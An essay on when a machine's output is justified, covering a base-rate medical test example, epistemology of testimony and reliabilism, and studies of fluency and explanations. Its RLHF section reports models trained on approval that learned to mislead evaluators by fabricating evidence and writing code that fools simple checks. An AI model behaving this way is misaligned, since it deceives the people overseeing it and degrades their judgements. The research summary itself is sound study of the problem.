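# Justifying machine reasoning: when an output must withstand examination and not only sound fluent

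## What it means to justify a machine's output

In philosophy, justification is whatever makes it reasonable to believe something. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have long debated what it consists of, mostly with human believers in mind and familiar sources such as eyesight, memory and other people's word. Computers are a newer source. A machine's output is whatever it delivers for someone to believe or act on, such as an answer, a prediction, a recommendation or a proof. Outputs now often come with stated reasoning, which is the reasons shown before or after the answer, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give those reasons.

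### One medical question, three answers

A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects it in 99% of the people who have it and gives a false positive for 5% of the people who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Suppose three machines produce these answers:

- The polished answer: "This is a highly sensitive test that identifies 99% of cases. Because it so rarely misses the disease, a positive result is strong clinical evidence, and the probability of illness is therefore 99%."
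- The terse answer: "0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995) = 0.0194. About 1.9%."
- The doubling answer: "The test misses 1% of cases. It has two possible outcomes, so we double this. About 2%."

The easiest way to find the right figure is to count people. Out of 100,000, 100 are ill, and the test catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 5% of them, or 4,995, get a false alarm. That makes 5,094 positive results, of which only 99, or 1.94%, come from ill people. The test is decent, but there are so many more healthy people than ill ones that false alarms far outnumber true positives.

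Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) / [P(ill) × P(positive | ill) + P(healthy) × P(positive | healthy)]

The numerator is the share of all people who are ill and test positive (0.001 × 0.99). The denominator adds the share who are healthy and test positive (0.999 × 0.05). *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) applies the rule to a mammogram with a 90% detection rate, 9% false alarms and 1% prevalence, and gets about a 9% chance that someone who tests positive is ill.

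The polished answer confuses the chance of a positive result if you are ill with the chance of being ill if you have a positive result. Medical students and professionals often make the same mistake and also forget about prevalence, according to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* (2024). In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 clinicians a similar question, with the same prevalence and false-alarm rate but no detection rate, and 11 answered correctly. In a 2014 repeat, 14 of 61 did. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine’s uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, asked 60 doctors and final-year students in Britain, and 10 were right. The most common answer all three times was 95%, apparently reached by subtracting the false-alarm rate from 100%.

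A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in a vast body of text, as *Revolutionizing Health Care* (2025) describes, and further training favours wording that suits a dialogue. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* (2023) points out that this procedure does not tie the model's statements directly to evidence. The model produces its stated reasons the same way, so it can give reasons for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

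### Three things to ask about an answer

Whether an output is true is a separate question from whether it is justified. The polished answer is false, and the other two are true if we accept 2% as a rounding, as Valetopoulou and colleagues did.

Another test is whether the stated reasoning is sound, and only the terse answer passes it. The flaw in the doubling answer shows when the numbers change. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* (2024) uses a disease with the same prevalence and a test with the same 99% detection rate, but with 1% false alarms instead of 5%. Counting again gives 99 ill people among 1,098 positives, or 9%. The doubling method still gives 2% because it ignores prevalence and false alarms, so it was close in the earlier case only by luck.

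Whether a reader is justified in relying on the output depends on who is reading and what else they know, as well as on the text. A statistician who redoes the sum has excellent grounds for accepting 1.9%, but a patient who picks that figure because it is the least frightening of the three has none, even though the belief is true.

The British survey tested real readers in this position. Participants answered alone, then saw a correct step-by-step response from ChatGPT-3.5. Thirty-six of the 60 changed their answer, and 30 of those 36 ended up right. Valetopoulou and colleagues report this as a rise from 17% to 83%, but the 83% covers only the people who changed their answer. At most 10 of the other 24 had been right to begin with, so the final share of right answers across all 60 must lie between 50% and 67%. At least 14 people therefore kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct solution.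 Valetopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that those who switched may have simply trusted the machine rather than followed the working, and the survey can't settle which.

### Truth, justification and showing your reasons

William Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, tied justification to the aim of holding a large body of beliefs with as much truth and as little falsehood in it as possible. (If the body could be small, one could score perfectly by believing only a few obvious things.) A justified belief does well by that aim, but it can still be false. Suppose a hospital has checked a machine against thousands of solved cases and found it nearly always right. A patient who knows this has good grounds for accepting its next output. If that output is the polished 99%, a patient who accepts it holds a justified false belief.

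Alston also held that justification comes in degrees and increases with the amount and strength of the evidence. This view suits machine outputs well, since one can nearly always check them a little more.

Suppose the same trusted machine produces the doubling answer. The patient's belief is true and, on the same grounds as before, justified, but it is still hard to call it knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what must be added to true belief to make knowledge, and Long's *Epistemic Justification* treats this as a question about justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that adding justification isn't enough. In a standard example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.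 The inferred belief is justified but true by luck, much as the patient's is.

Alston also objected, with some reason, to confusing being justified with justifying. Being justified is a condition a person is in, while justifying is the act of producing reasons. In his example, a person who can see milk on a table has a justified belief that it is there, without having done anything to prove it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, likewise left open whether a justified believer can state a justification. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, disagrees, arguing that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend the belief when someone asks.

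Readers can easily mistake a machine's stated reasoning for a justification, because the two look so similar. Testing can justify trust in a pocket calculator that gives no reasons, while a page of argument for a figure of 99% may do little to justify trusting that figure.

Having good reasons for a belief also differs from basing the belief on them. Epistemologists call the first propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. A nurse who knows the prevalence, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate has good reasons to answer "about 2%". If the nurse instead reaches that answer by doubling the miss rate, the belief is based on a bad reason.

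### Inside the reader or outside

Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer, or at least be part of the believer's mental life. On this view, two people whose mental lives are exactly alike are justified in believing the same things. Externalists disagree, holding that justification can also depend on whether a belief's source is in fact a good one, whether or not the believer can tell. The best-known version of externalism is reliabilism, on which justification depends on how often the process that produced the belief yields true beliefs.

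The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* sets out two well-known internalist cases against externalism. In one, Laurence BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was clearly unjustified and concluded that reliability isn't sufficient for justification. Many externalists can accept that, because they hold only that justification depends on something outside the believer, and it can depend on something inside as well.

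The "new evil demon" case is an objection to any requirement that justified beliefs be reliably formed. In this case, a demon systematically deceives someone whose experiences and reasoning match ours exactly, so that the person's beliefs are false. Internalists find it obvious that this person is as justified as we are. Some externalists reply that the victim has an excuse for believing falsehoods but not a justification.

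The evil demon thought experiment can be restated with machines and no demon. Two clinicians at different hospitals read the same correct output on identical screens, with the same training and the same assurances from the supplier. The first clinician's machine is sound. The second's has a corrupted update that nobody has noticed, and its output was correct only by accident. An internalist must call the clinicians equally justified, whereas an externalist can say that only the first is. I don't think we have to choose, because the two verdicts are useful for different purposes. The internalist verdict seems right for deciding whether to blame the second clinician, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the machine needs to know about the update.

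### Taking a machine's word

Few patients will do the sum, and few readers could check a harder output, so they accept it on trust. Philosophers have studied the same reliance on what other people say under the name of testimony.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can be justified in a belief without having the evidence for it, provided the layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson may be unable to gather, judge, or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig gave the example of his own belief in relativity physics, whose evidence he doubted he could ever master, given his struggles with freshman calculus. His main argument is that if relying on experts' reasons never justified a belief, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, which he considered absurd.

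This view requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. Any numerate person can get that evidence for the terse answer by redoing one line of arithmetic, but nobody can get it for the polished answer, because no correct calculation from those figures gives 99%.

Philosophers disagree about how much a reader must know about a source to be justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts hearing that your team won last night from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, allow you to believe what people tell you unless you have a reason not to.

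Hume's side has trouble explaining why small children are justified in believing their parents, whom they can't have checked up on, or why travellers are justified in believing a passer-by who gives them directions. Reid's side doesn't easily rule out gullibility. In one counterexample, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. It would be silly to believe the report just because you have no particular reason to doubt it.

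An unfamiliar machine seems to me closer to the notebook than to the passer-by. Reid's case relied on human nature, since people are disposed to tell the truth and listeners have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. We can't assume that either disposition carries over to a language model and its users. Somebody would have to show that it does, and that evidence would give users the positive reasons Hume's side asked for.

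### How new information removes a justification

A defeater is a consideration that takes away a justification. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with examples about sheep and widgets.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but then the owner tells her there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on the assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lights are shining on them to reveal cracks. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost the reason for thinking so.

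The polished answer can be both rebutted and undercut. The count of 100,000 people rebuts it by showing that 1.9% of those who test positive are ill. Someone could also undercut it without calculating anything, by pointing out that 99% is the share of ill people who test positive, and that you can't work out the share of positives who are ill from that alone.

Pointing out that the number of outcomes is irrelevant completely undercuts the reasoning in the doubling answer, but its conclusion, "about 2%", is still true. A reader who finds the bad step and concludes that the figure must be wrong has mistaken an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one. This is a natural mistake, and a serious one if the reader then goes back to 99%.

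A defeater can also undermine a premise. If the laboratory reports that its false-alarm rate was really 1%, the terse answer's conclusion no longer holds, although its method is still sound. Further information can in turn defeat a defeater. If a second machine gives a different answer, that is a reason to doubt the first, until somebody notices that the second machine misplaced a decimal point.

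### Calibration

Many outputs come with a degree of confidence, in words or as a percentage. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a machine marks 200 answers as 90% certain, it is well calibrated at that level if 180 of them are correct and overconfident if only 120 are. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer, only from many.

Each medical figure is a degree of confidence that a given person is ill, so the same check applies. If a machine told all 5,094 people with positive results that they were 99% likely to be ill, about 5,043 of them would have to be ill for the machine to be well calibrated, but only 99 are.

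Good calibration isn't enough to make an output useful. A machine that ignored the test and assigned all 100,000 people a risk of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them are ill. Bayes' rule is more useful because it assigns a risk of 1.9% to those who test positive and about 1 in 95,000 to those who test negative. Calibration also holds only over a stated range of cases. The doubling method looks well calibrated on this test but fails badly on the one with 1% false alarms.

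A machine's output can also change its readers' confidence. In the British survey, median confidence rose from 2 ("slightly" confident) to 4 ("fairly" confident) on a five-point scale after participants saw ChatGPT's response. We can't score their calibration on this scale, because nobody has specified what share of "fairly confident" answers should be right. The response was correct, so the rise was at least in the right direction. But everyone saw the same response, so we can't tell from the survey whether confidence would have risen just as much after a well-written case for 99%.

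## Fluency and polish as evidence

Other researchers have gone further than the British survey. They showed people wrong answers as well as right ones, varied the support that came with them, and counted how often people accepted each. Their results bear on most readers' habit of judging an argument partly by how well it reads.

### What counts as fluency

Fluency is how easily a text reads and how polished and assured it sounds. Psychologists often study a narrower concept, processing fluency, which *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines as the subjective experience of ease in processing a stimulus. This ease can come from things unrelated to the content. In one experiment the paper describes, people were more likely to believe that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly". In another,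 people read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and more often called them true when the print contrasted sharply with the background. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that the contrast had this effect whether or not the statements were true.

A text can be fluent even when its parts are incoherent with each other. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, give an example from ChatGPT. It first says that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

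An assured tone is part of fluency, but a stated level of confidence is a claim in itself. "There is a 60% chance that this is right" reads as smoothly as "this is certainly right".

Persuasiveness is a text's effect on its readers' beliefs. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, with 589 people who judged news headlines. Deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. But people found logically invalid explanations less credible, so readers do respond to some faults in content as well as to polish.

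Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable), utility (whether it helps the user do something) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output). An explanation can be plausible without being useful or faithful.

### Bullshit

Some philosophers think machine prose has a more serious problem than its style. Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, such as a student's confident remarks about a book the student hasn't read. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's point that bullshit "need not be false", though the bullshitter does misrepresent what he is up to.

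Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's purposes, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that this critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

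A pocket calculator doesn't care about truth either, but that is no reason to doubt its sums. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that engineers design calculators to get sums right. That's fair, but it moves the argument from the machine's attitude to its design and training, which researchers can test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), one such attempt, proposes a "Bullshit Index" for indifference to truth and looks for four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading people with true statements), weasel words and unverified claims. Its tests include 2,400 scenarios spanning 100 AI assistants. Training on human feedback made bullshit significantly worse, and prompting models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

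Even if the label fits, it describes only how a text was produced, not how often such texts are right. Someone reading a fluent answer still needs to know whether its fluency is a reason to believe it.

### Why good writing used to be a useful sign

The best case for judging by polish is that good writing used to take time and skill, and people who put in that effort often knew what they were talking about. Economists call this a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. Such a signal is informative when it is easier for able people to send than for everyone else.

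Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured such a signal on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for one-off coding jobs by submitting a price and a short written proposal. They scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because these took more effort and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. Observable characteristics such as reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, so employers had little other evidence of it.

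Once tailoring a proposal took little effort, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, more tailoring went with less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where nobody can signal ability through writing, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A tailored proposal can still read badly, so tailoring differs from fluency, but both were informative because they took effort.

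Something similar seems to have happened in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the complexity of papers' writing with how they fared in peer review. In papers that people wrote unaided, more complex writing went with better results. In papers written with a model's help the relationship reversed, and promotional language showed the same pattern. (Complex writing may be harder to read, so this is polish in the sense of sophistication, not ease.)

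*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examines 69,209 health informatics articles and finds that machine-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. It recommends judging manuscripts by their scholarly quality and accountability, regardless of the tools used.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows exactly how much polish is worth. In its odds form, it reads:

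odds that a polished answer is right = odds that any answer is right × P(polished | right) / P(polished | wrong)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a right answer is polished divided by the probability that a wrong answer is polished. If the ratio is above 1, polish is evidence that an answer is right. If it is exactly 1, polish is not evidence either way, and if it is below 1, polish is evidence that the answer is wrong.

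Suppose an author is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 60% of the author's right answers are polished and only 20% of the wrong ones are, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 12 to 1, so a polished answer is about 92% likely to be right. Now suppose a machine is also right 80% of the time, but 95% of its answers are polished whether they are right or wrong. The ratio is 1, so its answers are 80% likely to be right whether or not they are polished.

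Even if good answers are nearly always well written, a well-written answer is not necessarily likely to be good. That also depends on the false-alarm rate, which for polish is the share of wrong answers that are polished. Ignoring this rate was also the mistake in the example of the polished medical answer.

Reber and Unkelbach also use Bayes' theorem and reach a more favourable conclusion about fluency. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so if most of the statements people meet are true, the ones that feel easy will tend to be true. They count fluency as a reliable cue if people who rely on it judge correctly significantly more than 50% of the time.

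Beating chance is too low a bar, because judging a machine's answers by their polish can do that and still be less accurate than ignoring polish. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and polishes 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A reader who accepts the polished answers and rejects the rough ones will judge correctly 77% of the time, which is well above 50% but below the 80% they would get by accepting every answer.

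*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants. People found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already knew which were which. Ease seems to follow what a reader already believes, so it is least useful for the questions people most need help with.

People's habit of trusting statements that are easy to process can change. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, some participants were trained on statements where all the easy-to-read ones were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often. The effect also carried over from legibility to repetition, which makes statements easy to process for a different reason. This suggests that people learn from their surroundings how much to trust fluency, and that those who learned this from human writing could in principle relearn it.

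### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran experiments with 301 people for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were hard for both people and models, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

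The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore did not convey most of the useful information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt.

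A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference.

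The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but that doesn't make readers better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones.

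*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, of which four were, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated on the way to its answer), a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

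The table gives the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that readers accepted. The last column divides the first share by the second to give a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that a reader's acceptance is no evidence of whether an answer is right.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
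| | With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| | With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| | With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| | With one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| | With summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| | With full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| | With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

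All of these ratios are poor. Even the best, 1.44, only moves a 50% chance of being right to 59%.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made participants more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations for right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations for wrong answers 5.51. This is a clear case of a likelihood ratio near 1. Participants could see that a justification was there, but their ratings didn't reflect whether it was any good.

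Sources did better, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raising acceptance of right ones by 6. Some of this improvement presumably came from people checking the sources. When people clicked on a source, they were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but didn't click. But people who click may be more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

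In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", and single out arguments on both sides as the only condition that genuinely helped. Their own tables show that traces were informative, because they helped readers recognise right answers. Showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides, and better than the 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. The two formats helped in different ways, and the two-sided format is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

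The samples are also small. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about seven judgements, which could easily be chance. The gain from traces on right answers, about 15 points, is harder to attribute to chance, but it also needs to be replicated with more people.

In a side result from Palod and colleagues, people said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted only 35.6% and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Palod and colleagues warn against reading too much into this difference, because most of the answers in the second group happened to be wrong, so rejecting them was usually correct. Still, people's feeling that they had understood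 did not indicate whether the answer was right.

### Training machines to win approval

The experiments so far treat the machine as fixed, but developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict which responses people will approve of, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. If raters sometimes mistake a good-looking answer for a good one, the training rewards the language model for making its answers look good.

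*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that used small models, now several generations old. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide between two possible answers. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run tests on it.

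Evaluators approved more of the outputs after the model was trained, although correctness had barely changed. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the reward was based on general chatbot preferences, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing, when the reward was based on ratings of that task.

Training on evaluators' approval made that approval a less informative sign of quality. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Even if they had approved every right answer, the likelihood ratio for their approval would have been only 2.4 before training (1 / 0.410) and 1.5 after it (1 / 0.651).

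In the programming experiment, the reward didn't come directly from human ratings. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements agreed with each other. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but had fewer of the errors people usually look for, so it misled evaluators without being more fluent. On the reading questions, the problem looked more like polish, because the trained model picked out favourable evidence or made it up, and argued consistently for false conclusions.

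### Machine judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models to grade other models' answers. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect these models, so one might hope that a merely plausible explanation wouldn't mislead them.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read text and images. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The main set had 180 questions on medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers then added an explanation and changed nothing else.

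Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given a plain justification and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% without explanations to 12.6% with a plain justification and 11.7% with step-by-step reasoning.

A judge might reject fewer answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it has become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two using these measures:

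d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong, and a lower c means a more lenient judge.

Applying the formulas to the average rates gives rough estimates. Without explanations, the z values are −0.19 and −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, they are −0.53 and −1.15, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. Discrimination hardly changed, but leniency increased a lot. Cai and colleagues calculated d′ and c separately for each judge and got much the same result. The average c fell by about 0.4, a clear shift, while the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

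Although discrimination was unchanged, a judge's approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Judges accepted right answers 1.33 times as often as wrong ones without explanations, but only 1.24 times as often with plain justifications. Their rejections became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss that the judge was accepting many more wrong answers.

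The controls show that judges became lenient because the attached text specifically supported the answer in front of them, not because of fluency alone. Generic text with the shape of an explanation but no relevant content made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning from a different question made all 14 judges stricter, most of them much more so, even though it read just as smoothly. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical ones had no more effect than the others. A filter for flowery language therefore wouldn't catch the problem, which makes it harder to fix.

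Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient in a later test on different images. Telling judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's, so anyone relying on it would need to test it on their own model.

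### When polish still counts

Polished writing is still some evidence that a person knows the subject if they wrote it without a machine's help and needed that knowledge to write it well. An exam essay handwritten under supervision may qualify, but a job application written at home no longer does unless the employer can find out how the applicant produced it.

Finding a flaw in an explanation is often more informative than finding none. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation was contradictory (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). A contradiction is therefore a good reason to suspect an answer, although 12 explanations are too few to show that right answers never come with one. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer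 is right. All the right answers had consistent explanations, but so did three quarters of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and raises a 50% chance of being right to only 57%. Training of the sort Wen and colleagues studied might remove even that small increase, since their model learned to be consistent about false conclusions.

An assured tone can also be evidence if it is tied to the machine's chances of being right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't get better at answering the questions themselves, presumably because they could know that an answer was doubtful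 without knowing the right one.

A hospital or newspaper that uses one machine for one kind of question could also measure the ratio itself. It would collect a few hundred outputs, have someone rate their polish without knowing which were correct, and compare the ratings of the right and wrong ones. If the ratio were 2, polish would be useful evidence there until the model was updated or the questions changed.

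Clear writing also makes mistakes easier to find, whatever the ratio. The polished medical answer shows its faulty step, so an informed reader can spot the error in seconds, whereas a bare "99%" would have given that reader no reasoning to check.

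## Reliability without access to reasons

An answer given without reasons may still deserve belief if it comes from a source that is nearly always right, such as a pocket calculator. Reliabilists think justification consists mostly of this kind of reliability, in people as well as in machines.

### Process reliabilism

In its simplest version, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). Alvin Goldman reached this view in 1979 by comparing examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to unjustified beliefs, while eyesight, memory and good reasoning lead to justified ones, and the obvious difference is how often each leads to the truth. Goldman didn't specify exactly how reliable a process must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts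 the threshold below 100% but well above 50%.

Reasoning needs an extra condition, because correct arithmetic on wrong figures gives wrong answers. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if it tends to give true outputs when its inputs are true. A belief that comes from such a process is justified only if the inputs were justified too. Bayes' rule is conditionally reliable, so a nurse can justifiably believe the 1.9% in the medical example if the false-alarm rate came from the laboratory, but not if the nurse made it up.

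Goldman was writing about processes inside one person's head, but most of the processing behind a machine's output happens outside the reader's head. Sanford Goldberg extends Goldman's account to testimony, arguing that when you believe what someone tells you, your justification depends partly on how reliably that person formed the belief. If the same is true of machines, an output can justify belief even when nobody can follow how the machine reached it.

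### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways of lacking this knowledge. You might have no access to the steps, or you might have a complete log of them but be unable to check it in the time available.

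Opacity therefore depends on the observer. Durán and Formanek give the example of a program that only prints "hello world", which is transparent to someone who understands the processor's circuits. By contrast, a language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to check them all.

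If justification required checking every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the results of computer simulations. Durán and Formanek compare this to a problem in mathematics. Nobody can check a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time, so mathematicians use methods such as induction, which they have separate grounds for trusting. Durán and Formanek want separate grounds for trusting computers too, as doctors have for prescribing some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

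### Two definitions of a justified belief

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this approach to machine learning under the name computational reliabilism. He sets out two rival definitions:

- **Transparency:** a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
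- **Reliability:** a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. To get such an algorithm, people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators".

As worded, the transparency definition is too easy to satisfy. The doubling answer in the medical example shows its whole path. A reader who is sure that the machine followed that path meets both conditions but still has no good reason to believe the result. Defenders of transparency would presumably add that the path has to be a good one, but Durán's version of their view omits this requirement.

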